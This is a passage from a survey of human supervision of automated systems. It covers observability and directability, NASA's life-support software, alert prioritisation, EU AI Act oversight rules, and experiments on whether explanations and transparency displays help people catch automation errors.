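A log of commands does not meet this definition of observability because it omits both the process and the next action. An off switch provides very little directability, since Christoffersen and Woods want users to be able to redirect a machine "fluently" when they see a need to intervene.

In a 1997 test, NASA's life-support software fed carbon dioxide to a sealed chamber of wheat that people sometimes had to enter. Two imaginary versions of this software show what happens when one property is missing. Suppose an engineer at the console learns that a colleague has just entered the chamber.

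One version has an excellent display and no controls. The engineer can see that the software will inject carbon dioxide in ten minutes but can't prevent it. The display is still worth having because the engineer can tell the colleague to leave, but it wouldn't help the engineer save a colleague who was trapped.

The other version has a switch for every valve and pump but no display. The engineer could block the injection in a second but doesn't know it is due. A careful engineer might close the carbon dioxide valve whenever anyone enters the chamber, and that rule would work without a display because somebody foresaw the danger. With a less familiar problem, the engineer would be guessing and might close a valve that the software needed for something else.

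So each property has some value on its own. A supervisor can manage without a display if someone has foreseen the danger, and without controls if they can still change something outside the software. But few designers could promise that every emergency will meet one of these conditions.

### Ten challenges for an automated teammate

By 2004, research on joint activity had produced a list of ten challenges for designers who want automation to behave like a member of a team. Directability is one of them. Two more, on being predictable and on making status and intentions obvious, roughly cover observability. The remaining seven ask for more:

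| Challenge | What the system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Basic compact | Commit to the joint work, and signal when it can no longer do its part |
| Adequate models | Keep track of what the other participants intend and whether they are in trouble |
| Interpreting signals | Pick up on signs such as a person's pauses or rapid pace |
| Goal negotiation | Convey its goals, and revise them when the situation changes |
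| Collaboration | Treat plans as tentative, so that others can change them partway through |
| Attention management | Direct people to important changes without flooding them with minor ones |
| Cost control | Keep the time and effort of coordinating low |

Observability and directability concern what a person can do with the system, while most of these seven concern how the system responds to the person. That response can matter even when all the information is on display. When ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, the two wings produce unequal lift. The autopilot can correct for this, but the crew may not realize that it is doing so until the autopilot is close to its limit. They then take over late, and the aircraft may lurch. An instrument showing the corrections would make the problem observable, but a busy crew might not look at it. To manage their attention, the autopilot would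 have to signal that its corrections were unusually large while it could still compensate.

The usual solution is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a fixed threshold. Such an alarm tends to go off too early or too late because the threshold does not change with the circumstances.

Some of the challenges also conflict. A system that adapts to its operator's way of working may become harder for the operator to predict. Every signal takes time to send and interpret, so the need to limit the effort of coordination restricts how far a designer can go in meeting the other challenges. In 2004, no automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make when they work together, and none was in prospect. A more realistic hope was a teammate comparable to a novice or a young child, who takes things literally and anticipates poorly.

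Better technology doesn't necessarily make the list obsolete. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that more intelligent systems need more collaborative skill. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* uses observability, directability and common ground as headings for the interviews that engineers hold with experts before specifying a system. In the slides *When AI agents misbehave*, Woods (December 2025) was still asking how to design AI agents to act as collaborative players when disruptions arise. He thinks the current trajectory "is racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

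### Three tiers of control at NASA

NASA's life-support software shows in more detail what designers can build. Schreckenghost and colleagues constructed it from three programs that run at the same time:

1. The *planner* takes goals from people, works out which control tasks will achieve them, and puts the tasks in order of time.
2. The *sequencer* receives each task when it is due and breaks it down into steps that suit current conditions.
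3. The *skill manager* sends the commands to the equipment and watches for their effects.

During the air test, the crew's solid waste went into an incinerator every four days. For each burn, the planner changed the target gas levels in an airlock. The software also chose the best available source of carbon dioxide for the wheat, which might be the incinerator, the crew's air or a pressurized bottle. If a command didn't have the expected effect, the lower tiers reported this to the higher ones, and the software could choose different steps or make a new plan.

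An interface can show much more with this architecture than with MYCIN's. The planner keeps a timed list of the actions the software will take on the equipment. The software also pairs commands with checks on their effects, so it can report that it opened a valve and whether the gas then flowed. These checks can be wrong if the sensors are faulty.

### Summaries for someone who wasn't watching

The NASA engineers were supposed to spend most of their time on other work, so they needed to catch up quickly whenever they checked the system. Since nobody would be at the console to notice events as they happened, the software had to store them. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted summaries to include trends in the production and consumption of air and water. They also wanted each control action to appear with its intended and actual effects, and each anomaly with the software's response. An overview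 would show the activities the software had predicted next to those it had carried out.

Much of this information needs translating. The control program refers to a valve as v0102, while the engineers know it as the blower valve. The engineers also recognize operating modes, such as a start-up phase, where the program has only separate states. Even a correct account of an action may leave out effects that people care about. For example, turning on a fan moves air, but it also makes the crew's quarters noisier. Schreckenghost and colleagues put this knowledge in the interface because the control software does not need it. This keeps the control software simpler, but somebody must update the interface when the equipment changes.

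A screen that showed every plan, action, effect and trend for all four of the water system's subsystems could be so cluttered that it was harder to use than a list of valves. *Implementation of AI Techniques for "Intelligent" Interface Development* (Kolski, Le Strugeon and Tendjaoui, 1993) describes a solution for industrial control rooms, an expert system that uses 335 rules to decide what to display, when, and in what form. The rules take account of the state of the process, how serious the situation is, the operator's current task and requests, and whether the operator is unskilled, experienced or expert. In an uncommon abnormal situation, the system can remove all information and alarms that don't affect production or safety.

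The program shows alarms as soon as they occur, but it normally withholds advice until the operator asks for it or the situation becomes hazardous. The delay is meant to make operators work out a plan of their own, which keeps their skills up and makes them less likely to apply the program's plan without checking it. If the situation is getting worse and the operator hasn't accepted the plan without a justification, the program automatically shows its reasons in a second window.

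Kolski and colleagues therefore found a way to deliver an explanation without waiting for a question. However, the explanation arrives when the operator has the least time to read it. Hiding information is also risky because the rules may be wrong about what affects safety. A discarded sensor reading might seem irrelevant but be the best evidence of what has gone wrong. A more cautious designer could shrink such readings or move them to a second screen, with a mark on the main screen to show that they exist.

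### Whom to interrupt

Even a clear summary doesn't help an engineer who isn't looking at it. In the air test, the NASA software sounded alarms in the control room when it needed a person, but the room was usually empty, so the engineers had to keep interrupting other work to check on the system.

Schreckenghost and colleagues designed a notification service to replace these checks. For each type of event, the designers have to specify what counts as the event, who should hear about it and how. A person's role in the organization determines whether they are notified, and the event's urgency and the person's availability determine how. Each engineer has a *proxy*, a software agent that tracks the engineer's role, location, preferences and online status. If a pump fails at night, the on-call engineer's proxy might phone them at once, while a colleague who only needs to know about the repair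 finds a message in the morning. The preferences engineers set can't override the organization's rules about who must be told.

The service was also meant to report what people do. During the water test, engineers who had changed something by hand told one another by phone and email, and anyone they forgot might have been puzzled by the results. An extension would help people resume what they were doing before the interruption. By 2002, notification existed only in an early prototype, and both long tests had run without it.

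A monitor can easily send too many notices. One study of a pediatric intensive care unit found that 86% of alarms were false. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011) cite this figure in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* and conclude that such a rate would probably make a monitor useless in fast-paced operations. They built two *execution assistants*, programs that help one person follow a plan that many agents are carrying out. One followed Army units with hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles, and the other followed a handful of ground and air robots.

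An execution assistant estimates the value of an alert before interrupting anyone. That value depends heavily on the plan. If a vehicle is ten minutes late, the delay matters a lot when another unit is waiting for it in the open, and very little when its next task is an hour away. As a simplified example, suppose a warning has a 30% chance of preventing a 20-minute delay, so it saves 6 minutes on average. If the interruption takes 2 minutes of the user's time, the assistant should give the warning. If the user is handling an attack and an interruption would be as harmful as a 10-minute delay, it should wait.

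Wilkins and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of alert, including those for broken plan constraints, new opportunities, enemy activity and problems the assistant projects. The different kinds usually need different methods of monitoring. For example, GPS gives reliable locations for friendly vehicles, while reports of enemy vehicles are highly uncertain. The assistant also has to avoid cascades, in which a vehicle that falls steadily further behind sets off one alert after another.

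Experts in the two fields judged that less than 10% of the alerts were unwanted. This is good evidence that a program can avoid bothering people with unwanted alerts, even when a lot of data is coming in. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 86%, since an alarm can be true and still unwanted. It also covers only the alerts that the assistants gave. A program could keep that share very low by giving almost no alerts, so a designer would also want to know how many important events it missed.

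Errors in the system that produces a ranking also affect the ranking. The cooling controller's choice of the wrong sensor would have scored low on value, because nothing in the controller's stored facts indicated a problem.

### Explaining a surprise

An alert can report a change without giving the reason. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) describes a system that generates an explanation whenever its behavior differs from what its controller expects. The main example is a wind turbine that receives commands from a wind park's control system. That system can distinguish only three turbine states (shut down, running at reduced speed, and operating normally), but the turbine has others, such as adjusting its blades.

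The procedure works as follows:

1. The park orders normal operation.
2. The wind is blowing at more than 100 meters per second (far more than any real turbine could run in), so the turbine adjusts its blades instead.
3. A solver combines the park's model of the turbine, the turbine's model of itself, and the assumptions on each side. It checks whether all of these can be true at once, and finds that they can't.
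4. The algorithm removes the turbine's conflicting assumptions one at a time, beginning with those that have the greatest weight, until the rest are consistent.
5. Removing the assumption that the wind exceeds 100 is enough, so the turbine reports the high wind as its explanation.

Let *P* be the park's model, its assumptions and the requirement that the turbine follow its orders. Let *T* be the turbine's own model and *G* the turbine's assumptions about itself and its surroundings. If *P*, *T* and *G* are inconsistent, the explanation is a subset *E* of *G* whose removal makes them consistent. Ideally *E* is as small as possible, but the algorithm takes a shortcut that doesn't guarantee this.

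The resulting explanation is much shorter than a rule trace because it leaves out everything that went as expected, along with assumptions that played no part in the mismatch, such as the state of the battery. The recipient also learns from it what would have to change for the turbine to carry out the command. Because the mismatch triggers the explanation, nobody has to think of a question.

In these examples, though, the explanations go to another control system, and Alkhiyami and colleagues didn't test them on people. The method also produces an explanation only when the two models differ, so it gives none when a controller makes a mistake that looks normal from outside.

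Computing the explanations is slow for detailed models. The solver took 0.22 seconds when the turbine had 10 internal states, but 71.52 seconds when it had 31 states and longer sequences of behavior to check. Adding more systems increased the time less. In a second example, where a traffic controller directs cars that may brake for pedestrians, ten cars with nine states each took 0.60 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to run the solver live and plan to store explanations for expected problems, which would make them quick to deliver but require someone to anticipate the problems.

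### What it costs to model intentions

For the park, the expected behavior is a model that an engineer has written down. A human supervisor's expectations are harder to write down and may change several times in an hour. Critics of these designs can reasonably say that tailoring displays and notices to a person's intentions requires a model of the person, and that such models are expensive and often wrong. Kolski and colleagues sorted operators into only three levels of expertise, and Gilbert had doubted that programs could do much better than crude groups.

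A designer can avoid part of this effort by modeling the work instead of the person. Wilkins and colleagues use a plan that both the user and the program can read. It records who should be where and when, so the program can recognize a problem without inferring what the user is thinking. NASA's planner likewise needs its list of future tasks to control the equipment, and displaying the list takes fairly little extra effort.

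The saving is only partial, because Schreckenghost and colleagues still had to build a separate model in the interface to connect information from different parts of the control software. They found that the notification service also needed a detailed description of the field, which somebody had to develop and maintain. A plan also records only what people intended when they made it. If a commander decides that speed no longer matters but doesn't change the plan, the assistant will keep reporting every delay.

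This effort is easier to justify for a water system that runs for a year than for a program that somebody consults for ten minutes. It is also easier to justify where equipment and procedures rarely change, since every change means revising the models.

### Taking over part of the system

Even with good displays and well-chosen notices, the supervisor may need to change what the system is doing. NASA's software had *adjustable autonomy*, meaning people could vary how much control they left to it. The engineers could block an individual procedure or all commands to a subsystem. This is how they prevented the software from injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber.

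They could also take one sensor offline for calibration while automatic control continued, or change target levels and warning thresholds without shutting the software down. These controls could have helped the cooling operator, who had a faulty sensor and a single switch for the whole loop.

The engineers had several reasons to intervene. The microbes that cleaned the waste water clogged their part of the water system, so the engineers had to remove a layer of the colony by hand. In the air test, some of the wheat died after nutrients leached away, and people had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients. These were the first long tests of biological air and water recovery, so the engineers also had to tune the control strategies as they went. They would suspend a strategy for a while and type in revised actions.

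When a person takes manual control, the software may lose track of the equipment's state. Schreckenghost and colleagues therefore had the software continue to monitor everything while a person was in charge. When it took over again, its record included the effects of what the person had done. It could also still give warnings during manual control. If an engineer suspended the carbon dioxide supply during a harvest and forgot to restore it, the software could at least warn that the level in the plant chamber was too low.

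When several engineers give commands from different offices, two might unknowingly send conflicting orders, or one might start a manual task that the software is about to undo. The proposed interface would check who had authority to give a command, resolve conflicts and suspend any automatic task that got in the way. In 2002, the group had done only preliminary work on these functions.

### What the NASA tests measured

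In earlier life-support tests, engineers had staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With the new software, the air test typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus extra time for set tasks. For a period with regular incineration, the hours work out roughly like this:

| Work at the console | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Routine support | 6 to 8 |
| Incineration, 6 hours every four days | 10.5 |
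| Planting and harvest, 3 hours every 16 to 24 days | about 1 |
| Total | about 17 to 20 |

The total is about a sixth of the earlier figure, and incineration accounts for more than half of it. The "six to eight hours" alone would therefore exaggerate the saving, which is large either way.

The water system ran longer, and its control software operated 98.75% of the time between spring 2001 and spring 2002, with about four and a half days of downtime. Each week, one engineer supervised the system, could check it from the office, and was on call to go to the laboratory if something went wrong.

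Both results are good evidence that the automation was reliable enough to leave alone for long periods, but much weaker evidence about the interface. Console hours would have fallen even with a mediocre display, because the software had taken over the routine work. The comparison is also with earlier tests that differed in other ways, rather than with engineers who supervised the same software without the summaries. Fewer hours at the console also don't show that an engineer would notice a mistake in time. Schreckenghost and colleagues worried that people who rarely take part in control might lose track of the situation and get out of practice at handling anomalies.

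The most direct evidence about the interface is that the engineers liked the remote monitoring software, though lack of money had kept it basic, and soon asked for more remote features than the group could afford to build. Like the physicians who told Teach and Shortliffe that they wanted explanations, the engineers were expressing a preference. To find out whether such features help, a researcher would need to plant a fault and compare how quickly people detect and correct it with different displays. Later experiments on transparency came closer to this.

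### Oversight and explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats supervision and explanation as separate needs and assigns them to different people. Article 14 covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar control.

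These requirements come close to observability and directability, though the article is less specific about showing what a system will do next. A stop button would provide much less control than Christoffersen and Woods had in mind. NASA's engineers usually needed to suspend one procedure rather than halt the air supply.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. If a bank uses a high-risk system in refusing someone a loan, and the refusal significantly harms them, they can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like MYCIN's answers at the end of a consultation, this explanation is given on request and concerns a conclusion already reached. The right doesn't cover the Act's critical infrastructure category, which includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.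 The Act relies on oversight for these systems, which are among the most similar to those discussed in this section.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The original Act set August 2, 2026 for Article 86, but that article depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

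## Experiments on explanations and on continuous displays

Besides asking physicians and engineers what they wanted, researchers have run experiments to test whether people open explanations that are shown only on request, and whether a continuous display helps people supervise.

Nearly twenty years after the first article on MYCIN, Johnson and Johnson (1992) reported in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems* that very few studies had evaluated systems' explanations. They thought claims to have improved explanations were "vacuous" without such evidence.

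They also watched experts help novices carry out tasks. Only 17% of the explanations described a causal mechanism, and most of these came at the end of a task, to explain something that had already happened. Earlier, the experts mostly gave facts, and then instructions. The novices were learning rather than supervising, but the timing may still be relevant, because MYCIN's WHY offered reasons in the middle of the work, when these experts rarely described causes.

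### Who asks, and when

In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgments with the help of a knowledge-based system. The system offered Why, How and Strategic explanations, some before its recommendation (*feedforward*) and others after it (*feedback*).

Participants opened significantly more feedback than feedforward explanations, and significantly more Why and How explanations than Strategic ones. Expertise affected which kinds they opened but not the proportion. They opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system either very strongly or hardly at all.

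Strong agreement is the dangerous case for a supervisor. Dhaliwal's result suggests that the cooling operator, who agrees with the controller at 20 seconds, won't ask about the discarded sensor. An operator who has lost all confidence in the controller may not ask either, and might switch it off.

Participants who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments, but they did not find the system's explanations more useful. Those who used more feedforward explanations found them more useful, but their judgments were no more accurate. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore have kept the wrong type. The feedback explanations may not have caused the greater accuracy, however, because participants chose how many explanations to open, and careful people may both open more explanations and make better judgments.

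*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) avoided some of this difficulty by comparing two systems that contained the same information. One used hypertext that linked terms to the domain knowledge behind them, while the other used conventional text. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem.

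With hypertext, both experts and novices requested significantly more "deep" explanations, which supplied domain knowledge, and made significantly more accurate decisions. About 37% of the deep requests in the hypertext group came while people were making a judgment rather than reading about a concept in the abstract. Requests for How explanations made up 42% of deep requests with hypertext and about 28% without it. Since the content was the same, the improvement probably came from easier access to the explanations.

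Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, wrote a simulated expert system that matched products to manufacturing processes and tested it on 260 students. Some explanations appeared automatically, and others only if the student asked. Everett concluded that having to press a single key could affect whether someone viewed an explanation, and so indirectly how adequate they thought the system was.

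Gregor's *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working program for personal financial planning. They used explanations more on problems where the person and the program both had to contribute to the solution. The effect was larger for people who had explored the explanations more fully during an earlier, guided stage. People who used explanations more often also solved problems better, although this is again a correlation. This suggests that control room operators should practice with an explanation facility before they need it.

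Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, covered the empirical studies to that date, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They identified three circumstances in which explanations matter to users: when something looks anomalous, when the user wants to learn, and when the user lacks a particular piece of knowledge needed to take part in solving the problem. Well-designed explanations could improve performance and learning. But people appeared not to use them if getting them took "too much" effort, so Gregor and Benbasat advised designers to provide explanations automatically where this was fairly unobtrusive, or through hypertext links. They also wanted explanations to be specific to the case rather than generic.

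These results are reasonably encouraging for consultation, since people do open explanations and probably make better decisions when the useful ones are easy to reach. But if one keystroke deters a student who has nothing else to watch, having to type a command during a plant fault is likely to deter an operator more.

### What persuaded the auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations change what people believe about a system's conclusions. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for diagnostic auditing work. The system gave three types of explanation, which correspond closely to the trace, justification and strategy explanations that researchers had worked on in the 1980s. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification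 was the most effective at changing their attitudes.

Everett's much larger experiment with students had a similar result. Students who received justifications rated the system better on most measures, including some that had little to do with explanation, such as ease of use. Traces instead helped people duplicate the program's reasoning.

Gregor and Benbasat explain the advantage of justification using Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a *warrant* connects the data to the claim, and *backing* supports the warrant. In the car-repair example, the claim is that the fuel filter is clogged and the data are that the engine spluttered. The warrant is the rule that a spluttering engine may have a bad filter, and the backing is that petrol can't get through a clogged one. A rule trace stops at the warrant, as MYCIN's did with the tetracycline rule.

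Ye and Johnson chose auditing partly because nobody can readily check whether an auditor's judgment was correct, and they expected their findings to carry over to other fields where this is true. Acceptance is a natural measure in such fields, but it is ambiguous, since a good justification for a wrong conclusion might persuade an auditor as well as one for a correct conclusion.

### Acceptance and correct reliance

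A person relies on a system correctly by accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*. The difference from mere acceptance is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The two columns below describe an invented user before and after the program gains some very persuasive explanations:

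| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 70 | 94 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 |

With explanations, the user accepts the program's advice much more often and makes more correct decisions, because the program is usually right. But the user catches only 2 of the program's 20 mistakes, down from 10. The explanations therefore help someone who wants good decisions on average, but they make a supervisor much worse at catching mistakes, which is the supervisor's job.

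An experiment on explanations for supervisors therefore has to report results separately for cases where the system was wrong. Catching those errors is the supervisor's main contribution, and average accuracy can improve even when supervisors stop doing it.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's review of research on people working with AI, similarly reports that explanations from automated systems have improved trust in several experiments but at the risk of overreliance, which can occur even when the explanations contain no meaningful new information. Lee and See's account of how people come to trust automation, which the committee draws on, offers a plausible reason. People may trust a system because they follow its reasoning or because it makes them feel safe. They may also trust it because it uses the language of a competent colleague, so a program that talks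 like a pilot can gain some of the trust people would give a pilot, regardless of what it says.

### The evidence from machine learning

Most recent experiments concern *machine learning* systems, which derive their predictions from data and often have no readable rules to print. Researchers have developed methods, called explainable AI (XAI), to explain these predictions. For example, a lending program might list the facts about an applicant that counted most against the loan, describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, or show similar applicants from its data.

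Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles, three times as many as an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. The tasks all involved choosing between fixed options. Haag made two comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | Higher performance with the advice and explanations |
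| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | Small additional gain from the explanations |

Only the comparison with AI advice alone isolates the effect of the explanations, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the AI's prediction. Even the small gain from adding explanations may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects.

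The type of explanation made no significant difference across the studies. This doesn't contradict Ye and Johnson, who measured belief rather than performance. Haag's types also didn't include a justification in Clancey's sense. A list of the facts that influenced a prediction is closer to a summary of a trace, since it shows which facts the program used but not why they should matter.

Some studies also disagree with each other, which the small average doesn't show. Haag cites Wang and colleagues for the idea that an explanation can help people abandon a hypothesis they had fixed on too early. Bauer and colleagues, however, found that explanations changed how people weighed the available information and made them perform worse as a result. Both effects could easily occur in one control room, depending on whether the program or the operator started with the better hypothesis.

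Haag's outcome is task performance, which combines cases of right and wrong advice, as the last row of the invented example does. Performance could therefore improve slightly whether overreliance fell or rose. Given this result and the experiments behind the National Academies' warning, designers have little reason to assume that adding explanations will make people better at catching a system's errors.

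### Displays that stay on

The National Academies divide the transparency of an AI system into two parts. *Display transparency* gives a person a real-time understanding of the system's actions. *Explainability* gives backward-looking information about the logic or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. An explanation facility like MYCIN's provides explainability, while a screen that provides display transparency comes close to what Christoffersen and Woods called observability.

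The committee thinks that people who have to decide quickly will rely mainly on the display, and that explanations will help them later by improving their general understanding of the system. When people have time to read, both the display and the explanations may affect the decision directly. The committee acknowledges that others disagree. Miller, for instance, argued in 2021 that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to assess an AI system as it works, so they need the information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a review. On this view, the cooling operator would have learned about the sensor rule last week and could give the loops full attention today.

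The best-known scheme for deciding what to put on such a display is the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model*, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues introduced for military command and control. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Researchers commonly divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. SAT has three matching levels. For the cooling controller, just after it switches pumps at 110 seconds, they might look like this:

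| Level | What the person should learn | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and trying to achieve | "Started pump 2 to restore flow." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Sensor 2 reads 24. Sensor 1 reads 42 and is not in use." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain it is | "If flow is still low at 130, will open bypass at 180. Only one sensor in use." |

Level 2 is an explanation, so a display that follows SAT contains some of what MYCIN would have printed, but the operator doesn't have to ask for it, and it appears next to the system's current activity and next step. The levels are cumulative, so an experimenter can run one group of missions with level 1 only, another with levels 1 and 2, and a third with all three.

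### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) compared three levels of transparency in a software agent that helped participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles from a computer. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan as best and a second as an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each level, 24 in all.

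In three of every eight missions, the agent's top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. This is a good feature of the experiment. The person had a real chance of knowing better, just as the cooling operator might remember the new pumps, and the results separate accepting a good plan from rejecting a bad one:

| Addition to the display | Correct use of the agent's plan | Correct rejection |
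|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (level 2) | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty (level 3) | +2% | +14% |

Adding the agent's reasoning helped people use good plans and reject bad ones. Adding its uncertainty hardly affected the use of good plans but helped people reject bad ones, the opposite of what the persuasive explanations did in the invented example. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for supervisors. Trust and perceived usability also rose with transparency. Response time didn't increase, and neither did workload, whether rated by participants or measured objectively, although Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research had found increases in both.

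This result may not carry over to supervising a running controller, for two reasons. The participants chose between plans before anyone carried them out, so despite the military setting, their task was closer to that of MYCIN's physicians than to watching a controller at work. The agent was also wrong 37.5% of the time, and people who find that many errors have good reason to examine each recommendation closely. A supervisor has far less reason to check a controller that makes one mistake in 500 actions, so the same display may not help as much.

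### Operators in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that came closer to real supervision because they used licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant.

In the first two, the displays showed what individual components of the automation were doing: controllers, automatic programs, protections and *interlocks*, which prevent equipment from operating under unsafe conditions. These devices usually act unnoticed, and the crews performed better when they could see what the devices were doing.

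In the third experiment, the automation took over executing operating procedures, and crews could follow it on dedicated displays, but the benefits did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle from components to automation that acts more like an agent.

This null result matters because a program that carries out procedures resembles NASA's life-support software or the cooling controller more than an interlock does. The result has several possible explanations. A procedure may be harder to show because it has many steps, each with its own reasons. The crews may have paid less attention once the automation had the whole job, or the displays may have been poor. The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the way of presenting it, so its results don't show which was responsible. Still, they make it hard to claim that showing people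 more will reliably help them supervise.

### Workload, and weaknesses in the evidence

The wider evidence on display transparency is favorable but uneven. The National Academies cite Wickens and colleagues, who reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for the idea that transparency counteracts "out-of-the-loop" problems. These arise when people lose track of a process because automation has been handling it, and then struggle to step back in.

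Kunze and colleagues found that showing a system's uncertainty improved people's performance when they took over from automation, but also increased their workload. Several other groups found no increase in perceived workload from greater transparency. Endsley and Kiris found that the way a system presented its confidence affected how long people took to decide, so some of the disagreement may come from how the displays were designed rather than what they contained.

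Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, examined the experiments on SAT in particular and were not convinced. Task performance sometimes rose with each level, as the model predicts, and sometimes didn't. Workload effects were mostly weak and statistically insignificant. The evidence on situation awareness, which the model is named after, was thinner still:

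- Mercado and colleagues and two other groups reported no measurements of it.
- Selkowitz and colleagues found some of the predicted improvements, but they were small.
- Guznov and colleagues, whose participants supervised a robot as it followed a path, found no effect.

Skraaning and colleagues also criticize how researchers built the displays. Different experiments put different information at the same level, so a good result for level 2, for example, is hard to generalize. Some displays also repeated information from one level at another. Skraaning and colleagues wanted a baseline condition as well, because comparing level 1 with level 3 shows the value of adding information to a transparent display, but not the value of having one at all.

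More information can also do harm. In a 2009 control-room experiment that Skraaning and colleagues mention, showing operators the workings of the automation overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks. The cooling display in the table above has about thirty words for one loop, so an operator with ten loops would face about 300, most of them of no interest at any given moment.

### Automation that pilots could not see

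Skraaning and colleagues contrast this danger with the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the automation was hidden. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too high. In both crashes the sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings.

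The pilots had no display of what MCAS was doing or was about to do, and neither their manual nor their transition training mentioned it. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failure but later combined it with the indicator for another system. Even a separate light would have shown only that MCAS had failed, not that it was pushing the nose down.

An explanation on request would have been a poor substitute for the missing display. The aircraft's surprising behavior was an obvious thing to ask about, but the pilots were busy struggling to control it. The crashes don't isolate the effect of the display's absence, though, because training, maintenance, an already confusing cockpit and the reliance on a single sensor may all have contributed.

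Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should display everything. Electronic stability control in cars brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, and it saves thousands of lives a year without telling the driver how. A driver in the middle of a skid probably couldn't use the information. The case for a display is much stronger where the automation can make errors that a person could correct in time.

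### Explanations during the work

An explanation can also be given while people work, without a request or a permanent display. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues tested such explanations in a simple computer game. A person and a software agent had to find colored blocks in a set of rooms and deliver six of them in a given order, as fast as possible. Neither could see the other, and each could see the blocks in a room only while inside it. Without coordination, they would search the same rooms and fetch the same blocks.

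Sixteen people each played one session with explanations and one without. In both sessions, the agent sent messages about what it saw and did, such as "I'm going to Room C1". In the explanation session, it also gave its goal, such as going to Room B3 to search for an orange block. The agent sent the same number of messages in both sessions, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding short reasons to its reports.

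| | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| People who wanted more information | 1 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

The goals made no significant difference to the time (p = .95), but people had a significantly better idea of what the agent was doing (p = .03). Their rating of how well they understood its reasons barely changed, although the goals were meant to supply those reasons.

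Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons for the null result. Reading the longer messages may have taken as much time as the messages saved. Many people correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had little to learn from being told its goals. In most situations they could also guess the goal from the action. Luck in finding blocks and confusion between similar colors added noise.

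More participants might have revealed a difference, although the researchers doubted it because the averages were so close. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 118 and 81 seconds. If a person's two times were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 73 seconds faster with explanations to about 79 seconds slower. The experiment could have missed a real effect of a minute, or about a tenth of the total time.

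The game also gave people no reason to correct the agent, because it was competent and honest. Harbers and colleagues proposed a version with a less capable agent, such as a colorblind one. Knowing the agent's goal would probably be more useful in that version. If the agent said it was going to Room C2 for a green block, a partner who knew that the block there was red could correct the agent before it wasted the trip.

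### The comparison these experiments leave out

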